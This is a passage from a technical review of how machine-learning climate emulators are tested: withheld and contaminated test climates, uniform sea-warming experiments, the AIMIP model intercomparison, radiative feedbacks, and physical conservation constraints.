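In the first, carbon dioxide rose by 2 per cent a year for 70 years. The emulator followed SHiELD's global surface temperature and rainfall closely, but its stratosphere, the layer above the weather, changed in sudden jumps. Clark and colleagues suspect that the emulator had learned to associate each carbon dioxide level with a typical stratosphere. In the training data, the stratosphere happened to hold about 7 per cent more water at 2x than at 1x, and less again at 4x. The emulator's stratosphere became wetter and then drier in much the same way, although SHiELD's had no clear trend.

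In the second test, carbon dioxide quadrupled at once. SHiELD's lower atmosphere warmed over several years as the ocean did, but the emulator's moved almost immediately to its final state. It gained heat and moisture that no flux had supplied, which violates conservation of energy. The sea surface still warmed at about the right rate, but only because errors in the different heat fluxes cancelled, so checking the sea temperature alone would not have revealed the problem.

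In one experiment, the team held the atmosphere fixed and changed only the carbon dioxide concentration, including to levels outside the trained range of 1x to 4x. The emulator got the direction and rough size of the greenhouse effect right but missed its logarithmic form, in which each doubling has about the same effect. It also changed the amount of sunlight reaching the surface, which should not depend on carbon dioxide in this experiment. The ACE2-SOM results are therefore good evidence that the emulator can interpolate between settled climates, but very little evidence that it can extrapolate.

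The same group later traced the failures to training data in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, ran SHiELD nine more times for five years each. They warmed the sea by 1 kelvin a year and drew a new carbon dioxide level at random every 30 days, from a quarter of the 1997 concentration to 16 times as much. An emulator trained partly on these runs closely followed the response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. With the sea 4 kelvin warmer, its typical error in the pattern of air temperature change was only 0.22 kelvin. It needed 90 years of training data, compared with 120 for ACE2-SOM.

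This is strong evidence that an emulator can separate the two effects when its training data do, but it doesn't show that the emulator can extrapolate, because the new runs included seas up to 5 kelvin warmer and a very wide range of carbon dioxide levels. Long simulations can also reveal faults that shorter ones miss. The new emulator ran steadily for 1,000 years in three of four climates. In the fourth, its stratosphere lost nearly all its water in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 kelvin in about eight years.

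### Contaminated tests

A withheld scenario can contain climates similar to those in the training data. Public archives hold simulations of the past and of several possible futures, and developers train many emulators on a mixture of them. Suppose a developer trains an emulator on a high-emissions scenario and tests it on a moderate one. The moderate scenario's climate in 2080 may resemble the high-emissions scenario's climate in 2050. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* calls this problem data contamination.

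That benchmark, published in March 2026, avoids this by training networks only on simulations of 1850 to 2014. It compares two smaller networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM, with ClimaX, a large network that its developers had already trained on other climate data. Each network predicted monthly temperature and rainfall from carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and black carbon. The tests covered 2015–2023 and two scenarios up to 2100, one with deep emission cuts and one with very high emissions. Carbon dioxide exceeds its 2014 level in all three tests, so the networks had to extrapolate beyond the carbon dioxide levels in their training data.

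The team compared each error with the error on randomly withheld months of 1850–2014. Rainfall errors were 0.4 to 5.2 per cent higher for 2015–2023, depending on the network and on which of two climate models it emulated, and 3.5 to 8.4 per cent higher under very high emissions. ClimaX's temperature errors were also 6.3 to 8.2 per cent higher in that scenario, while those of the smaller networks were 2.7 to 4.6 per cent lower.

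These small changes come from networks that were inaccurate even on the historical test. Their error scores there were between 0.8 and 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators, so they had little accuracy to lose when the climate changed. ClimaX's earlier training also included historical simulations from the same archive, which the paper says blurs the boundary between seen and unseen data. Splitting the data by date is worth copying, but the percentages are weak evidence of how well a good emulator would extrapolate.

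Tuning can also cause contamination. If developers try many settings and keep those that work best on a withheld climate, that climate has influenced the emulator even though it was never in the training data. The weather a test starts from should also be new to the emulator. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) compared an emulator's response to raised carbon dioxide with that of a physics-based model. Its physics-based simulations started from ten years of a control run that had been withheld from the training data.

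### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

A simulated past climate can also serve as the withheld case. In the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons, while carbon dioxide was close to its pre-industrial level. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a pre-industrial simulation by CESM2, a US climate model. They then ran the emulator with the winds, surface heat fluxes and sunlight from CESM2's mid-Holocene simulation.

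The test required little extrapolation. In each ocean region, at most 0.01 per cent of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities lay outside the range of the pre-industrial simulation, compared with up to 0.7 per cent in a simulation of warming caused by carbon dioxide. The timing of the seasons and the pattern of the forcing were new.

The emulator reproduced much of the seasonal change. In the tropical Pacific, its change in the seasonal cycle of surface temperature correlated with CESM2's at 0.84. In the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, the correlation for the change between spring and autumn was 0.87, but the emulator's change was only about two-thirds as large as CESM2's.

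The emulator's long-term change in temperature was much less accurate, particularly at depth. The pattern of change had a correlation of 0.37 with CESM2's in the top 200 metres and 0.01 between 200 and 1,000 metres. The emulator missed the slow cooling of whole ocean basins and did poorly in the northern Pacific and Atlantic. Subel and Zanna also trained a version with the flow of fresh water into the ocean as an added input. It did better in some basins but worse in the Southern Ocean, so the missing input does not explain the failure.

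Even the success near the surface should be interpreted cautiously, because the heat fluxes came from CESM2's own mid-Holocene run and already reflected the ocean's response. They therefore contained part of the answer. To find out how much, Subel and Zanna trained another network that received only the surface forcing, not the state of the ocean. For the long-term change in the tropical Pacific, this network's correlation with CESM2 was 0.77, higher than the emulator's 0.64. For the seasonal change below the surface, its correlation was only 0.27, so the emulator's 0.87 there is better evidence that the emulator had learned something about how the ocean evolves.

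Further training made the emulator's response to mid-Holocene forcing worse. The emulator was trained to minimise mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth, over sequences of four and later eight months. Subel and Zanna compared versions saved at different stages of two training runs. Most versions had similar errors on the pre-industrial climate, between 0.18 and 0.36 degrees, but their responses to the forcing differed widely. In the Pacific, the correlation with CESM2 was between 0.44 and 0.70 early in training and later fell to averages of 0.21 in one run and 0.12 in the other.

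A likely reason is that slow changes hardly affect the training score, just as gradual warming hardly affects the score of an atmospheric emulator trained on six-hour steps. Subel and Zanna had already given extra weight to slowly changing layers, but this had little effect on the response. They suggest that the network may also rely too heavily on the surface forcing, because training always supplies the correct forcing values and so does little to make it learn the ocean's own dynamics.

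They noticed the late decline in the mid-Holocene results, so they reported an earlier version of the emulator instead of the one with the lowest loss. This was a reasonable choice, and they disclose it, but it means the test climate influenced which version they reported.

### Learned parameterizations in a warmer climate

Researchers can test a hybrid model's learned component on its own or as part of the model. In an uncoupled test, they give the component a correct state of the atmosphere and check its output for one step. In a coupled test, the component's output changes the simulated atmosphere, which then becomes the component's next input.

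Small errors can grow in a coupled run. Suppose that clouds and rain should remove 1 per cent of any excess humidity every half hour, but the learned component adds 1 per cent instead. Its error in a single step is only 2 per cent of the excess. After ten days, or 480 steps, the excess should have shrunk to less than 1 per cent of its original size, but with the learned component it would have grown to about 119 times its original size. A real simulation would reach conditions unlike any in the training data well before then, and the component's output might become even less accurate. The extra moisture would also change the winds, which carry more moisture in or out.

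Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, tested networks against SPCAM, a climate model that runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside each of its grid columns. For each of four sets of inputs, they trained 330 networks to replace the cloud simulations on a planet covered entirely by ocean. They then coupled the networks to the climate model with the sea 4 kelvin warmer. The training data did not include this warmer climate, so the networks had to extrapolate.

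Most of the simulations crashed within a year. With the standard inputs, 4.5 per cent survived. Survival rose to 13 per cent with relative humidity, a "climate-invariant" input whose range changes less with warming. Adding the previous step's heating and moistening to relative humidity raised it to 14 per cent, and adding wind, ozone and the angle of the sun instead raised it to 23 per cent. Uncoupled tests did not predict this ranking. In the warmer climate, the networks with wind, ozone and sun angle had larger single-step errors than those with relative humidity alone, yet more of their coupled runs survived. Lin and colleagues concluded that better inputs help but do not replace training data from several climates.

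A later scheme did much better without any warm training data. In *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on one year of SPCAM's present climate, this time with realistic continents. They coupled it to a conventional climate model, CAM5, and ran it for ten years with the sea 4 kelvin warmer, and it did not drift. Its average rainfall typically differed from SPCAM's by 0.92 millimetres a day, about the same as CAM5 with its ordinary parameterizations (0.89). It also reproduced much of SPCAM's increase in heavy rain, which ordinary CAM5 greatly underestimated.

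The network's inputs include information about convection in the two previous time steps. When Han and colleagues removed this memory, the simulation crashed after 10 days in the warm climate and after 28 days in the present one. This model therefore needed memory to stay stable in both climates, but memory is probably not enough by itself, since most of Lin and colleagues' networks with a simpler form of memory also crashed. The two studies also differ in network design, inputs and geography, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most.

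Han and colleagues' results support the conclusion that the relations their network learned also hold in SPCAM's warmer climate. This is more limited than their claim that the network learned the physics behind the statistics. The main results come from one trained network, and Lin and colleagues' survival rates show how much networks trained for the same task can differ. The scheme produced too much cloud water, and some polar surface temperatures were wrong by up to about 5 kelvin. Because sea temperatures were fixed in advance, the cloud errors could not affect how much the ocean warmed. A run with an ocean that responds to the atmosphere would be a harder test.

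### Imitating a model that may be wrong

An emulator that copies its reference model's faults, such as SHiELD's missing Madden–Julian Oscillation, still passes all these tests. ACE2-SOM also scores well for reproducing two other questionable features of its reference model. The reference model kept sea ice fixed, which removes a process that strengthens warming near the poles. SHiELD also warms the eastern tropical Pacific in a pattern resembling El Niño, as many physics-based models do, and Clark and colleagues note that scientists still debate whether this agrees with observations.

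The tests are still useful for rejecting methods. If a method cannot recover a withheld climate from complete, consistent simulated data, there is little reason to trust it with the real climate, where the data are worse. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method may work on climates simulated by one model and fail on those simulated by another.

Researchers can reduce this weakness by treating several physics-based models as the truth in turn. In *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations*, Immorlano, Tavares and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 models from CMIP6, an international archive of climate simulations. They wanted to know how far to correct simulated temperatures towards observations. Too little correction leaves the models' biases in place, while too much can erase their information about future warming.

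Their emulator learns the probability of each possible daily temperature map, both for a climate model, p(model), and for the observations, p(obs). It then draws maps from a combination of the two:

p ∝ p(model)^(1 − γ) × p(obs)^γ.

The result follows the climate model when γ = 0 and the observations when γ = 1. To choose γ, the team treated each of the 17 models in turn as the real world. They gave the emulator that model's output only up to 2024, along with full simulations from the other 16, and compared the result with the withheld output for 2025 to 2100. The best γ fell from 0.94 in 2025 to between 0.77 and 0.84 in 2100, depending on emissions, so the climate models should get more weight further into the future.

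Correction reduced the median error in yearly global temperature from 0.47–0.56 degrees to 0.24–0.38 degrees. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because the team chose γ using the same 17 experiments, although the formula for γ has only three adjustable numbers. A bigger problem was that the stated uncertainty was too small. When the model MIROC6 stood in for the real world, the range meant to contain its temperature in 90 per cent of years did so in only 62 to 72 per cent. Applied to real observations, the method gives a range of projected warming late this century that is less than a quarter as wide as the range across the original models, and probably too narrow.

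Modelling centres often publish several versions of one model, and a withheld version is easier to predict if a close relative stays in the training data. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes another emulator, therefore sorted 32 models into 13 families and withheld the future scenarios of a whole family at a time. It grouped the models by the first four letters of their names, which is a rough method because models with different names can also share code. The paper also warns that the test measures how well the emulator predicts a withheld family, "not how well it would predict a withheld real world".

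Immorlano and colleagues acknowledge that holding out each model in turn cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model warmed the eastern Pacific too much, an emulator would score better on each of the 17 tests by doing the same. Evidence of such an error must come from outside the set of models, for example from observed trends or from a physical argument about why the models go wrong.

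## Warming the sea surface by 2 and 4 kelvin

A physical argument is also useful where no reference simulation exists. For example, a researcher can warm the ocean in an emulator trained on ERA5 and see whether the atmosphere responds sensibly. In the uniform warming test, the researcher adds the same amount, usually 2 or 4 kelvin, to the sea surface temperature everywhere and leaves carbon dioxide unchanged. Modellers have used this test on physics-based models for decades. Zhang and Merlis (2025) point out in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* that the test is simple to set up, the atmosphere settles quickly, and theory explains the main changes.

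A change is a good benchmark if theory explains it and physics-based models agree on it. Both conditions matter because the models may share an error, and theory alone often gives the direction of a change but no reliable estimate of its size.

### Changes that a sound model should produce

Saturation humidity is the most water vapour that air can hold before some of it condenses. It rises by about 7 per cent per kelvin, or about 14 per cent for 2 kelvin of warming and 31 per cent for 4. Relative humidity over the ocean tends to change little as the climate warms, so the air's actual vapour content rises at nearly the same rate.

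This extra vapour makes the upper air in the tropics warm more than the surface. Rising air expands and cools, but its vapour releases heat as it condenses, which offsets part of the cooling. In a warmer climate, the air starts with more vapour and releases more heat on the way up. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven physics-based models with the sea 4 kelvin warmer. In these models, the tropical air between roughly 9 and 16 kilometres up warmed by about 2 kelvin for each kelvin added to the sea.

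The direction of this change is a better test than its size. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* reports that physics-based models simulated almost twice as much warming in the tropical upper air as actually occurred between 1981 and 2014. A learned model that simulates somewhat less warming there than they do could therefore be right, but one that simulates no more warming there than at the surface is probably wrong.

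Land should warm more than the ocean, even if only the ocean is warmed directly. High in the tropical atmosphere, winds even out differences in temperature, so the upper air warms by a similar amount over land and sea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sea surface warms by 2 kelvin and the air several kilometres up by 3. If the air over land is completely dry, nothing condenses in it, so its temperature falls with height at a fixed rate and the ground must also warm by 3 kelvin. Most land is moister than this, so it warms by between 2 and 3 kelvin. In physics-based models given the observed sea temperatures but no increase in greenhouse gases, land warmed by 0.60 kelvin between 1981 and 2014, compared with 0.90 kelvin when the models were given all the forcings.

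Global rainfall should increase by about 3 per cent per kelvin, less than half as fast as water vapour. Condensation heats the atmosphere, which must radiate that heat away, so rainfall can increase only as fast as this radiative cooling does. The seven models that Chen and colleagues analysed averaged 3.4 per cent per kelvin and differed little from one another. An emulator whose rainfall rose by 7 per cent per kelvin would have learned to increase rainfall at the same rate as water vapour, without the limit set by radiative cooling.

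Physics-based models disagree about how much less sunlight clouds will reflect in a warmer climate, so clouds do not provide a pass mark of this kind. Most of the models predict that the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, will weaken, but their estimates range from 0 to 4 per cent per kelvin. If an emulator differs from a physics-based model on clouds or the Hadley circulation, either model could be wrong.

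### Eight models on the same test

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gives different learned models the same task. Henn and colleagues based its first phase on a comparison of physics-based atmospheric models that began in 1989. Six groups submitted eight models. They were to train the learned parts only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, using observed monthly sea temperatures and sea ice, with 2015–2024 as the test period. The groups ran each model five times to estimate how much of a result was due to chance. They also repeated the simulation with the sea surface 2 kelvin warmer, and again with it 4 kelvin warmer.

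The project included versions of ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM, as well as ArchesWeather, DLESyM from the University of Washington and Nvidia, and MD-1.5 from the University of Maryland. ArchesWeather works with daily averages, and MD-1.5 advances a month at a time. The eight entries are not all independent. NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD are the same model with output at two resolutions, and ArchesWeatherGen builds on the forecasts of ArchesWeather. DLESyM's training data run to June 2016, so it was trained on the first year and a half of the test period.

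The models did not receive the carbon dioxide concentration. Because it rises steadily, a network can use it to identify the date and memorise when individual events happened, such as the major El Niños. Leaving it out prevents this, but sea temperatures rose over the same decades, so a network may learn to predict from sea temperature some changes that carbon dioxide caused. The omission also affected models unequally. ACE2.1, the version of ACE2 in the project, failed to reproduce the historical warming, although a similar version that received carbon dioxide had.

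Over the historical period, most of the learned models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, the only physics-based model in the comparison. This was partly because they were trained on ERA5. They also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño slightly better. In the test period, the learned models' errors grew, and most of the models predicted temperatures that were too low.

The models differed much more in their warming trends. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 kelvin between 1981 and 2014. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* found that both versions of NeuralGCM followed this closely, while ACE2.1 warmed the land only slightly and MD-1.5 cooled it a little. cBottle-1.3 tracked the observed warming until 2014, then cooled towards its long-term average. By 2015–2024, the land warming in ACE2.1, MD-1.5 and cBottle-1.3 was 0.85 to 1.1 kelvin less than in ERA5.

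ArchesWeather's trend looks better than it is because a straight line through the whole period counts an abrupt jump in land temperature as gradual warming. The jump happened in the 1980s or early 1990s, at a different time in each run, and began in the stratosphere. When the researchers fitted the jump separately, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming fell by 34 per cent in ArchesWeather and 19 per cent in ArchesWeatherGen.

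The models disagreed most when the sea was 2 or 4 kelvin warmer. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM warmed the land more than the ocean, much as GFDL-CM4 did. The two ArchesWeather models warmed both but without the extra warming over land. ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 warmed the air over the ocean too little and cooled the land. Even at 2 kelvin, *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* measured about twice as much disagreement about land temperature as in the historical runs. Rainfall responses also varied widely, although most models increased rain in the tropical rain belts, as GFDL-CM4 did.

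The three models that cooled the land had also underestimated land warming the most in 2015–2024. With so few models, this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a recent decade withheld from training can give an early warning. The trend within the training period is less useful, since cBottle-1.3 had matched it. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) similarly concludes that a good historical simulation is necessary but not sufficient for credibility.

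### Rainfall, land and the upper air

Zhang and Merlis studied the response to 2 kelvin of warming in more detail, using earlier public versions of ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM. They ran each model for ten years at the present sea surface temperature and ten years at the warmer one. This version of ACE2 takes carbon dioxide as an input, so they gave it the same concentration in both runs. Their physics-based reference was AM4, which is also the atmospheric part of GFDL-CM4. The two studies' references are therefore not independent of each other, which matters most for responses on which physics-based models disagree.

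All three learned models got the increase in global rainfall about right, at close to 3 per cent per kelvin. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduced the expected pattern, in which wet regions gain water and dry regions lose it. Zhang and Merlis could not check cBottle for this pattern because it does not output evaporation. The heaviest daily rain in the tropics, the amount exceeded on one day in a thousand, increased by 3.1 per cent per kelvin in ACE2, 3.8 in NeuralGCM and 4.5 in cBottle, compared with 4.6 in AM4.

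Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models can do this because the historical record already contains the relations they need. Saturation limits humidity in today's weather as it will in a warmer climate. Tropical rain is weak until the vapour above a given spot would make a layer of water about 50 millimetres deep, and it increases steeply with any further vapour. A network that has learned both relations will produce more rain over a warmer sea.

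The agreement on average rainfall also depends on errors that partly cancel. In a warmer climate, the air needs more vapour before heavy rain begins. This threshold rose by about 10 millimetres in NeuralGCM, much as in AM4, but too little in the other two models, which tends to produce too much rain. In the moistest air, rain increased less in all three learned models than in AM4, which tends to produce too little rain. These errors may not cancel as well at 4 kelvin or in a single region.

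The models did worse on temperature. cBottle warmed the land too little. ACE2 warmed some land areas but cooled others, as well as the high latitudes. In both models, the global average air temperature rose by less than the 2 kelvin that Zhang and Merlis had added to the sea. cBottle also outputs its own sea surface temperature, and even that rose by less than 2 kelvin.

Neither ACE2 nor cBottle warmed the tropical upper air much more than the surface. This also affects the winds, because the westerly jets depend on the temperature contrast between the tropics and higher latitudes. In AM4 and NeuralGCM, the tropical upper air warmed strongly and the jets strengthened. In ACE2 and cBottle, the winds strengthened in some narrow latitude bands and weakened in others, with no clear relation to the present jets.

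NeuralGCM came closest to AM4 on land warming, upper-air warming and the jets. Zhang and Merlis think its dynamical core is an important reason. This is plausible, because the core calculates how air motions spread heat from sea to land and keeps the winds consistent with the temperatures. But NeuralGCM also differs from the other two in its training, and DLESyM, which has no dynamical core, simulated more warming over land than over ocean in AIMIP.

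NeuralGCM's results were also worse with more warming. In the 36-year runs by Chen and colleagues, the air near the surface warmed by 0.97 kelvin per kelvin of sea warming in the 2-kelvin test but by only 0.75 in the 4-kelvin test, where the seven physics-based models averaged 1.05. NeuralGCM's air warmed by 1.9 kelvin in the first test and 3.0 in the second, so the second 2 kelvin of sea warming added only about 1.1 kelvin. In physics-based models, the air warms almost in proportion to the sea. A test at 2 kelvin alone would not have revealed this weakness in NeuralGCM.

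Chen and colleagues found other faults. NeuralGCM moved the southern jet towards the equator, whereas the physics-based models moved it towards the pole. It also cooled the tropical air near the bottom of the stratosphere far too much. Changes in carbon dioxide and ozone caused most of the cooling there in recent decades, but neither gas changed in this test. NeuralGCM had probably learned that the stratosphere cools when the sea warms, because the two happened together in ERA5.

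The model can also become unstable. In Zhang and Merlis's experiments, it failed when 2 kelvin was added to one average of past sea temperatures but ran for ten years when 2 kelvin was added to another. The public version drifted and eventually failed on three types of Nvidia chip, so Zhang and Merlis used Google's chips instead. Anyone who wants to rely on a published result should repeat it on their own hardware.

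### An energy response that would run away

The amount of cloud change is uncertain, but there is a firm limit on the total change in radiation. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, write the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as

N = F + R.

N is the net energy entering the climate system, F is the forcing, for example from added carbon dioxide, and R is the change in radiation caused by surface warming. The uniform warming test changes only the sea temperature, so F is zero and N equals R. Dividing R by the warming gives the feedback, in watts per square metre per kelvin. In a stable climate the feedback is negative, so a warmer planet loses more energy, which limits further warming.

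In cBottle the feedback was positive. The model reflected much less sunlight almost everywhere outside the deep tropics, so it absorbed more. It also emitted more heat to space, but not enough to compensate. Zhang and Merlis repeated the experiment with two other random seeds and got consistent results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is impossible for the real climate. Suppose that 2 kelvin of warming makes the planet absorb 5 more watts of sunlight per square metre and emit 3 more watts of heat. The feedback is

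(5 − 3) / 2 = +1 watt per square metre per kelvin.

The planet now gains 2 watts per square metre, which would warm the ocean further. Each additional kelvin adds another watt, so the warming speeds up. In a well-mixed ocean layer 50 metres deep, 2 kelvin of warming would become 4 in a little under five years and 8 in another five.

If the planet instead absorbed 1 more watt and emitted 5 more, the feedback would be (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. A forcing of 4 watts per square metre would then warm the planet by 2 kelvin, because at that point the extra energy lost would balance the forcing.

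The test does not produce runaway warming because the researcher fixes the sea temperature. The simulated weather can look normal throughout the run, and the problem appears only when someone adds up the radiation. It would become obvious if a user connected the model to an ocean that could warm.

ACE2 had a negative feedback, as it should, but a weaker one than AM4. How much weaker depends on whether we divide by the warming of the sea surface or of the air. Suppose the planet loses 2 more watts per square metre after the sea warms by 2 kelvin and the air by only 1.25 kelvin. The feedback is −1 if we divide by the sea warming and −1.6 if we divide by the air warming. Zhang and Merlis note that using the air warming brings ACE2 closer to AM4, but only because the air in ACE2 warms too little. cBottle's feedback is positive, which is the wrong sign, with either choice.

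Zhang and Merlis could not run the energy test on NeuralGCM because the version they used does not output radiation at the top of the atmosphere. NeuralGCM did best on temperature and wind, but we cannot infer from those results that it would do well on this test.

### Local warm patches

cBottle behaved differently when Zhang and Merlis warmed the sea in local patches. The planet then lost more energy, as it should. They think this is because a warm patch resembles events in the training data. During an El Niño, for example, part of the Pacific warms by a few kelvin while most of the ocean changes little. The record contains several such events, but no month in which every part of the ocean was 2 kelvin warmer than usual. cBottle could therefore interpolate between known cases for the patches but had to extrapolate for uniform warming.

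Warming only patches of the ocean is also a useful test of cause and effect, because clouds should respond differently in different places. Warming the western tropical Pacific, where air rises in deep storms, also warms the upper air over distant parts of the ocean. This makes the air there more stable, which favours low clouds that reflect sunlight, so the planet loses energy. Warming the sea off the west coast of South America instead breaks up the low clouds above it, so the ocean absorbs more sunlight.

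Van Loon and colleagues tested whether ACE2 had learned this by dividing the ocean into 109 overlapping patches. They warmed and cooled each patch by up to 2 kelvin in separate 12-year simulations, for a total of 2,616 simulated years. The resulting map of the effect on global radiation resembled the average map from five physics-based models, although the local effects were weaker.

Van Loon and colleagues then used the map to estimate how ocean warming since 1870 had changed the radiation. For each place, they multiplied the observed change in sea temperature by the effect shown on the map, then added up the results. The energy lost to space should have increased as the ocean warmed, but the ACE2 map showed no such increase. One reason may be that adding up patches is only an approximation. The physics-based models also gave quite different answers depending on whether the patches were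 warm or cold. But the method is not the only problem, because ACE2 also failed to match the yearly radiation in ERA5 when they ran it with the full historical sea temperatures.

*Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) repeats the experiment with ACE2 trained on a physics-based model, EAMv3, which can supply the correct answer for every patch. The emulator's map was similar to EAMv3's overall but differed significantly for some patches, especially in the subtropical north-east Pacific. The paper suggests that the training simulation contained too few patterns of sea temperature. A good result on patches is encouraging, but as cBottle demonstrates, it does not show that a model will handle warming across the whole ocean.

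### What the model receives over land

Some failures may come partly from how modellers carry out the test. Many networks need a complete global map as input, but there is no sea surface temperature over land, so the modeller has to fill in a value there. This fill value can make the warming in the input non-uniform.

cBottle-1.3, for example, receives 290 kelvin (17°C) for every land point. Where the sea off a coast is at 288 kelvin, the land in the input map is 2 kelvin warmer than the sea. The 4-kelvin test raises the sea to 292 but leaves the land at 290, so the land is now 2 kelvin colder than the sea. Land covers about 29 per cent of the globe, so the average of the whole map rises by only about 2.8 kelvin. A network that responds to large-scale contrasts or averages in its input might cool the land for this reason alone.

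The table combines the fill methods that Henn and colleagues describe with the results of their warming test.

| Model | Input over land | Did the modellers warm it too? | Response of the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| cBottle-1.3 | A constant 290 kelvin | No | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | A constant average value, with a mask that marks it as missing | No | Cools |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | A constant average value | No | Warms, but no more than the ocean |
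| DLESyM | Values interpolated from the sea on either side | Yes | Warms more than the ocean |
| ACE2.1 | The model's own land surface temperature | No fill value | Cools |
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Values learned in training | No fill value | Warms more than the ocean |

Fill values cannot explain all the failures. ACE2.1 cooled the land without using fill values, and the ArchesWeather models warmed it even though they used a constant fill value. Henn and colleagues conclude that the design of the network must matter too, particularly how sensitive the network is to changes across large areas.

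The fill values may also have made DLESyM look better than it is. Its input values were raised by 4 kelvin over land as well as over the sea. A mask makes the network less likely to use the land values but does not prevent this. Some of the land warming DLESyM predicted could therefore come directly from the warmer input rather than from the ocean's effect on the air, so its success is weaker evidence than NeuralGCM's.

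Modellers could measure the effect of warming the fill values by running the test twice with the same network, once with the values warmed and once without. If the land response differs greatly between the two runs, the test has mostly measured the fill method. Readers of a published result need to know at least whether the modellers warmed the fill values.

### Whether the test is too artificial

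The ocean will never warm by the same amount everywhere, and it will not warm by 4 kelvin while carbon dioxide stays at its recent level, so a developer might reasonably object that a model can fail this test and still do well on realistic scenarios. Henn and colleagues also caution that the results may not show much about how useful a model is in climates close to the present one.

The objection about carbon dioxide has some merit. Clark and colleagues found with earlier versions of ACE that a network trained only on data in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide rise together can attribute much of the warming to carbon dioxide, and will then respond too weakly when only the sea warms. It may still give a reasonable answer in a scenario where both rise together again. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because ACE2.1 never received carbon dioxide as an input and still predicted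 cooling over land.

A model that depends on sea temperature and carbon dioxide rising together is of limited use for predicting what would happen if emissions stopped, because carbon dioxide would slowly fall while the ocean stayed warm. Physics-based models can simulate such cases because they calculate the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately.

Learned models can pass the test as well. The version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD's historical simulations cooled the land when the sea was 4 kelvin warmer, and SHiELD's own simulation showed that this was wrong. Clark and colleagues' later emulator, trained on data that included much warmer seas, got the response right. The test is therefore hard but fair, although models trained only on ERA5 have no such warm seas to learn from.

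The objection that real warming is uneven is weaker. Any warming pattern is a global average plus local differences from it, and uniform warming tests a model's response to the average. A model that gets this response wrong can get the total right only if other errors happen to cancel it. Warming patches of the sea surface tests the response to the local differences.

A model that cools the continents when the ocean warms should not be used to predict land temperatures for 2080, even if it reproduces past climate very well. It may still be useful for the present climate, for example to generate many possible versions of a recent winter. NeuralGCM's results at 2 kelvin are a reason to take its land warming seriously at about that level of ocean warming, but not at 4 kelvin, where its warming was too weak. They are also not a reason to trust its predictions of the southern jet, which moved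 the wrong way.

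## What conservation laws and other physical constraints can guarantee

Some physical laws hold in every climate, so a user can check them in a simulation of 2080 without knowing what 2080 will be like. The total mass of the air, excluding water, stays the same. The amount of water in the atmosphere changes only through evaporation, rain and snow. The atmosphere's energy changes only when energy crosses its top or bottom. A neural network does not automatically obey these conservation laws. Training makes its errors smaller, but a network with small errors everywhere can still create a little air, water or heat at every step.

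A small energy error does little harm to a weather forecast, but it can matter more in a climate simulation because the forcing from carbon dioxide is also small, only a few watts per square metre. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) warn in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* that energy errors of about that size can keep the effect of the forcing from reaching the simulated surface and ocean.

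### Penalties, fixed layers and corrections

One way to impose a law is to add a penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to minimise:

L = aP + (1 − a)MSE.

MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions, P is the mean squared violation of the laws, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Training minimizes only MSE when a = 0 and only P when a = 1.

In the 2019 paper, networks replace the small cloud simulations inside SPCAM on a planet covered by ocean. A network trained without a penalty had an MSE of 156 and a P of 458, while one trained with a = 0.5 had an MSE of 177 and a P of 5. A penalty reduces violations but does not eliminate them, and here it also made the network less accurate. If a is 0.5, the loss is 307 for the first network and 91 for the second, so training favours the one that nearly obeys the laws. If a is 0.01, the losses are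 159 and 175, so training favours the more accurate one.

A fixed final layer removes violations of conservation laws almost completely. The network predicts most of the outputs, and the layer computes the rest from the laws. If three terms must add up to zero and the network predicts 5 and −3 for two of them, the layer sets the third to −2. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, built such a network to conserve energy, water, heat radiation and sunlight in every column of air. It met all four laws to about one part in 10¹¹, and its mean squared error was within 3 per cent of the best unconstrained network's. The outputs that the layer computed had larger errors than the others, probably because errors in the predicted terms carry over into them. Giving these outputs extra weight in the loss reduced the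 problem.

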